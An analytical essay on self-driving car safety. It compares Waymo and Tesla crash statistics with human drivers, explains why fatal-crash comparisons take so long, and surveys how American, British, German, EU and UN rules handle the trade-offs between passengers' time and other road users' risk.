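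Other features of the comparison skew it both for and against Waymo. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says its fleet drives about four times the average human share of overnight miles. Crashes are more common then, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for it, which makes Waymo look worse. But almost half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%, and its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

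### Is the benefit shared evenly?

Waymo's benchmark shows large reductions in crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but the uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank the three groups. The smallest reduction in the table is for rear-end crashes. Waymo's rate for these is roughly half the human rate, but they make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected with human drivers, because other types fell more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA. Comparing the mix requires no mileage data, but it doesn't measure rates, so it can't show whether a type's share is larger because those crashes are more frequent or because others are less frequent.

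In most of these rear-end crashes, the other vehicle seems to have hit the Waymo. In the IIHS data, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo in 13 two-vehicle crashes, and a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle in two.

Braking hard can protect whoever is in front of a self-driving car, but it puts the people behind at risk. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo in Phoenix that braked and changed lanes after a dog entered the road. Another vehicle then hit the Waymo from behind. The collision adds to Waymo's crash count, but the statistics don't record whether the manoeuvre saved the dog.

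Neither Waymo's summary nor the IIHS study separates children from adults, so these records can't show whether children benefit as much as adults. This matters because publicly available pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults.

### Did assertive driving change the crash rate?

Waymo's cars became more assertive during 2025. Waymo published totals up to December 2025, covering 170.7 million miles. Subtracting these from the newest totals leaves about 100 million miles, nearly all driven in the first half of 2026.

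| Crashes per million miles (number of crashes) | Up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.71 (122) | 0.61 (61) |
| Airbag deployment | 0.28 (48) | 0.32 (32) |
| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 0.33 (57) | 0.31 (31) |
| Pedestrian injured | 0.03 (5) | 0.02 (2) |

Chance could explain all of these differences. The figures give no sign that the new style made the cars more dangerous, but they don't confirm the claim by Waymo's David Margines that it made them safer. The first period includes most of 2025, when the style was already changing. The second period adds Atlanta, including some miles from 2025, and the cars' routes and software changed in other ways too.

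Comparing software releases would settle this, and Waymo should have the data to do it. Outsiders can divide its published record by date and place but not by software release, because Waymo pools them all. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cites the constant software changes as a reason for caution about the totals. The IIHS study can't help because its data end in 2024, before the new driving style.

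Minor collisions might show an effect sooner because they are more common. But according to Waymo's release notes, NHTSA changed its crash-reporting rules in June 2025, and companies no longer have to report many minor collisions. A fall in reported minor collisions after that date could reflect only the new rules.

Researchers outside Waymo track its overall crash trend. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports figures from a dashboard that Matthew Raifman and colleagues built from government data. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the fleet grew. Its crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to under six in 2026. The robotaxi was standing still in 82 of the 186 Waymo crashes in the county in 2026 up to early October. These figures don't isolate the effect of assertiveness.

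### Why deaths take so long to compare

Fatal crashes are too rare for a quick comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 cases of a human driver being in a fatal crash over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. If a fleet has the same rate, then

chance of no fatal crash = exp(−miles driven ÷ 45 million)

After 136 million miles, this chance is about 5%. If a fleet has had no fatal crashes by then, we can conclude, at the usual standard of evidence, that its rate is lower. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national average of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022. At that rate, the distance needed rises to about 224 million miles.

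A fleet that has some fatal crashes must drive much further. If its true rate is half the human rate in the IIHS study, it would typically need to drive about 540 million miles, over which it would have six fatal crashes instead of the 12 expected at the human rate.

At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, saying it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. It counts fatal crashes among those with serious injury or worse, and it had three of those, so at most three of the crashes it could classify were fatal. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

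The effects of small changes to a driving policy are even harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% drop in injury crashes after an update, Waymo would need to record about 1,500 injury crashes with the old software and nearly as many with the new. At its current injury crash rate, that would take more than two billion miles with each version. Engineers will have replaced the software long before then, so they have to judge most such changes by simulations, hard braking and near misses.

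### Tesla's claims

Tesla makes similar claims for FSD. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about these claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). According to their letter, Tesla's chief financial officer said after the launch of its Austin robotaxis that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a human. Elon Musk later used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. The letter draws heavily on a May Reuters investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy, and it lists four problems with Tesla's comparison.

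- Tesla counted its own crashes with an airbag deployment but compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category.
- It compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact. NHTSA uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on data that the cars transmit automatically, so it could miss crashes that destroy the transmitter.

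The airbag comparison could make a fleet look much safer than it is. If ordinary cars have two towed crashes for every crash in which an airbag deploys, a fleet exactly as safe as average would appear 50% safer.

The age of the cars probably matters less. In a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. This implies that recent models had about 20% fewer injury claims than average, which is far too small a difference to explain an 85% reduction.

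The five-second limit leaves out crashes in which FSD creates a danger and the driver takes control more than five seconds before impact, while a 30-second limit would include crashes that the driver caused after switching FSD off. Tesla could publish the results for both limits.

Former Tesla workers who labelled video from the cars also told Reuters of repeated incidents, including near misses with children. Their accounts are evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often, because the workers may have seen an unusually large share of clips in which something went wrong.

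These problems make Tesla's multiples unreliable, but they don't prove that FSD is more dangerous than human driving. The public evidence on Tesla's robotaxis is weaker still. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a comparable crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis, and a figure for supervised cars is not a valid substitute.

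### The driver in a supervised record

Even a perfect comparison for FSD would measure the software and its human supervisor together. Leaving aside crashes that the driver causes,

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver fails to correct

Suppose one policy makes an error every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash if left uncorrected, and drivers correct 99.9% of these errors. A second policy makes such an error every million miles, but its drivers have stopped paying close attention and correct only 90%. With drivers, both policies crash once per ten million miles, but without them the first would crash 100 times as often as the second.

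The IIHS warns that monotony makes drivers less attentive when they supervise these systems, and that many drivers trust the systems too much. Improving the software can therefore make drivers supervise it less carefully. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and may switch it off where they expect trouble.

Supervision also hides how the policy trades off risk and time. If FSD takes a gap that is too small and the driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the mistake doesn't appear in crash records. Records of when drivers intervened, together with simulations of what the car would have done otherwise, would reveal much more about this trade-off.

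### What crash totals leave out

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from motorways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". Sataua reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure six days earlier. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get round police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt, and paused its driverless motorway trips nationwide.

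These events would not change any number in Waymo's comparison, which leaves out motorways and counts only crashes. It also excludes cases where a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Illegal manoeuvres that don't cause a crash still matter, because they may have exposed other people to risks those people hadn't accepted.

Near misses also matter, but crash totals leave them out. When a car passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist, the total doesn't change, even if the cyclist is frightened and decides to take another route. If enough cyclists avoid a street, crashes there may even fall. The totals also leave out delays, including those to ambulances that robotaxis block, and any time that self-driving cars save their passengers.

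Markey and Blumenthal want companies to report traffic violations, sudden stops, interference with emergency vehicles, and incidents involving school buses, pedestrians and cyclists, even when there is no crash. These reports would fill some of the gaps in crash records, but they would not show whether the cars frightened anyone.

Totals can also hide risk that moves from one group to another. Suppose Waymo's cars had passed cyclists more closely to save time, and had injured 18 instead of nine. Injury crashes would have risen from 183 to 192, and the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. Cyclist injuries would still have been 72% lower than with human drivers.

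### Does a lower total settle the ethical question?

Some people think the crash figures are already decisive. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes a doctor named Slotkin, who compares the figures to results from a medical trial. Researchers stop a trial early if the treatment works so well that continuing to give other patients a placebo would be unethical. Waymo estimates that its cars have been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, so delaying the cars over a minor flaw could hurt more people than it protects.

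This is a strong argument for letting such cars replace average human drivers on the streets where they have a good safety record, but it doesn't automatically extend to motorways, new cities or other companies' cars. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo also says its comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

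The benefit also depends on what the cars replace. If a Waymo has 18% as many injury crashes per mile as a human driver, it reduces total injury crashes only if more than 18% of its miles replace human driving. Miles driven empty, or with passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, add crashes. Waymo says that overall traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but a fleet that replaced no human driving would add crashes however little traffic grew. Many of Waymo's passengers would probably have gone by car otherwise, so the total has probably fallen.

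The argument is less useful for deciding how the cars should drive, because that choice is between different settings of the same car. Both versions in the cyclist example are much safer than human drivers, so both pass Slotkin's test. But one injures nine more cyclists than the other to save its passengers time. A comparison with human drivers can't show whether that time is worth nine injuries, because that is a question about how the policy should weigh time against injuries.

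## Who sets the trade-offs: makers, riders and regulators

In the United States, the company that builds a self-driving car decides how to weigh time against injuries in its driving policy. The company itself certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, none of which covers how an automated system should drive. NHTSA reacts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. It also publishes voluntary guidance, and on 31 July 2026 it asked the public which topics an update should cover, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

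California also requires operators to hold a permit, which gives the state a faster way to intervene. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 over the risk of driving in construction zones, but the incursions continued (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from motorways, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV acted within a week of the latest incident, without waiting for anyone to establish a defect or design a remedy.

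Congress may weaken states' influence over these trade-offs. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, aims to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework, according to the law firm Sidley Austin in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### Notices for cars without a driver

Until July 2026, a California police officer who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had nobody to ticket, as officers in San Bruno discovered. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, now lets officers send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice must include the alleged violation, its time and place, and the car's number plate, according to a summary by the California Legislature (2026).

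California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains how police report traffic violations by self-driving cars. After a traffic stop, the officer can leave a notice of noncompliance in the car, where the company keeps the registration papers. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. If the officer reasonably believes that the car put someone at risk of injury, they can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours.

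The memo sets no fine for the violation itself, but a company that forwards a notice late may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. Assemblymember Ting's office (2024), which sponsored the law, expects the notices to give the DMV enough data to adjust permits. There seems to be no public count of the notices police sent in the first five months, so it is too early to tell whether this works.

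Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports the widely shared figure that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, all for illegal parking. Waymo paid $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. A fixed fine works like a penalty in a cost function, because a company can keep stopping illegally wherever doing so is worth more than $115 to it. A company would find it harder to treat the threat of losing its permit as a routine expense.

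### Careful and competent

In Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must authorise a self-driving car before it reaches the road, and can do so only if it can drive itself safely and legally. A Statement of Safety Principles will guide that decision. The principles must be designed to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer overall.

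The government published a draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the final version will go to Parliament in 2027, depending on the outcome of the consultation.

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash, and anything safer than the average driver. The government chose the first. It argues that this is stricter than the average-driver standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that an even higher standard would delay cars that could save lives. It rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, partly because small early fleets could not produce enough data to show they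 had met it.

The draft instead lists ten kinds of behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, acting predictably and adjusting to the weather. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, much as De Freitas and colleagues suggested.

Principle 6, which says a car should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", comes closest to a rule on dividing risk. The draft doesn't give a baseline for measuring the increase. The hypothetical Waymo fleet that passes cyclists more closely, for example, injures 18 instead of nine. It meets the principle if the baseline is human drivers, because it still lowers the risk to cyclists by 72%, but it doubles that risk compared with the same fleet leaving more room.

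Under Principle 10, if a maker supports its safety claims with data from human drivers, those drivers should be unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This could affect learned policies, because the maker could not defend a rolling stop by showing that most people do it.

None of the ten principles mentions delay, so a car that waited five minutes for a perfect gap would arguably satisfy all of them. British examiners, by contrast, mark learner drivers down for undue hesitation. Unless the assessors decide how much time self-driving cars should give up for safety, the makers will decide.

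### May a car mount the pavement?

In 2018 the Law Commissions asked the British public whether a self-driving car should ever break a rule, either by mounting the pavement to avoid a collision, let an ambulance through or keep traffic moving, or by exceeding the speed limit within the margin that police tolerate. They also asked whether a car might ever edge through a group of pedestrians, putting anyone who refused to move at some risk of injury. Soni and Fox's experiments later explored a version of that policy.

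Suppose, as an invented example, that one ambulance in 100 is on its way to a cardiac arrest, and that a 30-second delay lowers that patient's chance of survival by four percentage points. Blocking an ambulance for 30 seconds would then cause, on average, one extra death in every 2,500 cases. Creeping onto an empty pavement at walking pace to let the ambulance pass is very unlikely to be that dangerous. But this holds only if the pavement is empty and the car has correctly recognised an ambulance. People who are blind or use a wheelchair also rely on pavements being free of cars, and a self-driving fleet might drive onto pavements far more often than human drivers do.

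Existing British rules don't settle whether a self-driving car may mount the pavement to make way for an ambulance. The Highway Code forbids driving on the pavement except to reach property or in an emergency, and it advises drivers making way for an ambulance to avoid mounting the kerb. Under the draft principles, cars should follow the Code and interact safely with emergency services, but the principles don't mention the pavement. The Act allows some flexibility, since a car counts as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low.

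Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule to put itself in a minimal-risk state, which normally means stopping. The car then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may be elsewhere, and the supervisor decides. For example, a robotaxi stuck behind a delivery van would need the supervisor's approval to cross a solid line. This makes a particular person answerable for each exception, but it delays everyone behind the car, and a remote human can make mistakes, as the one who misjudged the Austin school bus did.

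American makers oppose turning traffic law into a federal requirement for software. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), accepts compliance as a design goal but objects that states and cities write the rules, that the rules often call for judgement, and that keeping a separate software version for every jurisdiction is unworkable. Makers already have to handle local rules, since their cars drive under them. The objection about judgement is stronger, because a regulator cannot test a car against a rule whose exceptions nobody has written down.

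### Whose life counts

Germany was also the first country to regulate whom a car may put at risk. In 2017 a government ethics commission led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, published 20 rules. Under these rules, when a crash is unavoidable, software may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It may aim to reduce the number of people hurt, but those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. The 2021 law made the ban on weighing personal traits a technical requirement.

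EU rules for fully automated vehicles now contain a similar ban. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a car facing an unavoidable choice between risks to human life may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put its occupants' lives above those of people outside.

These bans would rule out most of what the Moral Machine measured. But they apply to emergencies, and the EU's rules for ordinary driving are much vaguer. The car must keep "appropriate distances" from others, avoid disrupting traffic, adapt to risk and give human life the highest priority. The rules don't specify a minimum distance from cyclists, and the manufacturer sets the criteria for acceptable remaining risk. One of the few numerical limits applies to vehicles, such as buses, carrying passengers who are standing or not wearing a seat belt. Outside emergencies, and where no traffic rule applies,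 these vehicles may not accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2.4 metres per second squared.

An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020, which included Jean-François Bonnefon of the Moral Machine team, addressed ordinary driving. The group argued that pedestrians and cyclists suffer a large share of the harm on the roads, and that cars may have to treat them differently to give them the same protection as everyone else. It said cars should adapt to these people rather than make them adapt to a new danger. The EU's rules reflect this advice only weakly, because they say that a car's strategy for avoiding collisions "should" take vulnerability into account, but use "shall not" to ban weighing personal traits.

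The German and European bans don't prevent a car from slowing down more for a child than for an adult, even though this treats people differently based on age, a personal trait that partly determines vulnerability. The bans cover only cases where someone's life is unavoidably at risk, and slowing down usually means that nobody's is. Britain's draft principles explicitly ask cars to be considerate around children and older people.

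Few cars will drive under these rules soon, because makers can register only 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type in the EU per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted the limit only for cars that park themselves.

### The United Nations rules

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One is a regulation for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, including Britain and the EU members. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave these countries six months to object. The regulation is not yet in force, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

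The other is a technical regulation under a treaty that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own adoption process and may accept all, part or none of it. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into law.

A manufacturer must run a safety management system, monitor its cars on the road, report incidents and record data. Its main task is to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these requirements than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

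The draft required cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and said their driving "shall not cause" a collision. According to Sidley, it set no numerical performance requirements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation thinks the ban on causing collisions is unachievable and the comparison with a human driver can't be measured. It would prefer a standard based on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure.

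Under the UN rules, the maker still proposes the trade-offs but has to defend them in writing to an authority, which is more than American law requires. The effect of this requirement will depend on whether the authorities ask how a car weighs a cyclist's risk against a passenger's time, or only whether the total risk is low enough.

### The ethical knob

Passengers could also make the choice themselves. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), the legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor propose a dial that sets how much the passengers' lives count compared with other people's, ranging from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The car combines that weight with the probability of harm to each group.

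Their main argument is legal. Many legal systems excuse a person in mortal danger who harms someone else to save their own life. An engineer who programs a car in advance is in no danger, so can't claim this excuse, but a passenger might. The knob would therefore return the decision, and the responsibility for it, to the person whose life is at stake.

The philosopher Patrick Lin had criticised adjustable ethics three years earlier, in an article for Wired. Lin argued that choosing a setting looks premeditated if the owner can foresee that it will hurt someone. This weakens the comparison with a driver in sudden danger, since an owner who chooses a setting in advance has as much time to think as an engineer.

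Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, argue that personal settings would leave everyone worse off. They see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result nobody wants. In the invented example below, a selfish setting lowers its own passenger's risk by one unit and raises everyone else's by three.

| Settings | First passenger | Second passenger | Pedestrian |
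|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars impartial | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the first selfish | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Only the second selfish | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| Both selfish | 12 | 12 | 16 |

Each passenger is one unit safer with the selfish setting, whatever the other does. But if both choose it, both end up worse off, at 12 instead of 10. Gogoll and Müller conclude that even self-interested people should want the state to impose a common setting that minimises risk for everyone in traffic.

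The pedestrian has the most to lose in this example but no control over the setting. Car users' self-interest is not enough to protect pedestrians, since two passengers could agree on a setting that made both of them safer at a pedestrian's expense. For a common setting to be fair, people outside the cars need a say in it.

### Would people buy an impartial car?

A setting common to all cars could fail if it discourages people from buying them. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan report six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also wanted other people to buy such cars. But when participants in another survey imagined riding with a family member, they rated their own likelihood of buying one at 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a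 car that protected its passengers.

The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation, but 21 if the law required cars to sacrifice passengers to save more lives. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying a safer technology.

People were more generous in Krügel and Uhl's experiment, where death was only a possibility, than in the surveys, which asked about certain death. Tolksdorf and colleagues' collective planner added so little risk to its own car that passengers would hardly notice. Neither study measured what people would buy, but both suggest that a law on dividing everyday risk would meet less resistance than a law on sacrificing passengers.

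A robotaxi passenger hires the car for 20 minutes and probably compares price and waiting time, not whom the car would protect in a crash. The temptation to favor passengers over other road users may then shift to the operator, which can attract customers with faster trips.

### Choosing a style when others bear the risk

Tesla's speed profiles already let passengers adjust the trade-off between time and safety to some degree, although the company presents them as a matter of style. Passengers can harmlessly choose the cabin temperature or a scenic route, but when they choose a brisker driving style, they get all the time saved and bear only part of the danger.

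Suppose a brisk driving profile saves 60 seconds per trip and adds one in ten million to the chance that somebody is seriously injured. A fifth of that risk falls on the passenger and the rest on people outside the car. Suppose too that the passenger considers a serious injury as bad as losing a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The passenger's share of the added risk is then equivalent to losing 20 seconds, so the brisk profile looks worthwhile to the passenger. If everyone's risk is counted at the same rate, the added risk is equivalent to losing 100 seconds, which outweighs the 60 seconds saved.

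The best argument for letting passengers make this selfish calculation is that human drivers already make it every day. But drivers who speed can lose their licence or go to prison, while someone who selects a profile in a driverless car may face no such consequences. Britain's 2024 Act, for instance, generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The penalties that restrain human drivers would have to fall on the company instead, giving it a reason to limit the profiles it offers.

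A regulator could allow different driving profiles as long as even the most aggressive one keeps the risk to people outside the car below a common limit. Passengers could still choose gentler braking or a longer wait for a gap in traffic. To enforce the limit, the regulator would need measurements of how each profile drives around pedestrians, which makers don't publish.

### Should makers publish the numbers?

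The German ethics commission wanted the guidelines for programming these cars to be as transparent as possible and reviewed by an independent body. European regulators have taken up review more readily than publication. Britain's Department for Transport considered a principle of explainability but left it out, saying other parts of the system could deal with it better.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects even to some forms of confidential disclosure, because a safety case reveals a company's design choices and its reasons for them, and outside reviewers create more opportunities for leaks. It wants regulators to demand as little information as possible and to publish redacted versions "where appropriate".

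This is a good reason to keep source code and training methods secret, but a weaker reason to hide how a car behaves. A rival can learn how much room a robotaxi gives cyclists by following it with a camera. A company could publish that distance, how fast its cars pass parked cars near a school, what gaps they accept in a left turn and how long they wait before crossing a solid line, without revealing how the software produces these behaviors. For an end-to-end policy, such measurements may be all there is to publish. The Alliance itself asks for objective performance measures based on specific scenarios, and their results would be easy to compare.

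Publishing has drawbacks. A maker might tune its cars to the published scenarios and neglect others, so testers would have to vary the scenarios. People might also exploit what they read, for example by stepping in front of a car they know will stop, though anyone who lives near a robotaxi depot will learn that the cars stop even if nothing is published.

The most serious objection concerns lawsuits. The Alliance warns that American courts give plaintiffs wide access to company documents, and it wants to stop plaintiffs from using internal safety analyses as admissions. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi found evidence for this fear. He gave mock jurors cases in which a carmaker had decided against a safety improvement, and they tended to punish the company more harshly if it had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the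 lives at stake.

A maker that calculates how many seconds of travel time it trades for each injury may be worse off in court than one that never does, even if their cars drive identically. Legal protection for published figures would reduce this disadvantage. The protection should cover the calculation but not the choice of trade-off, because otherwise a company could escape liability for a reckless choice by publishing it.
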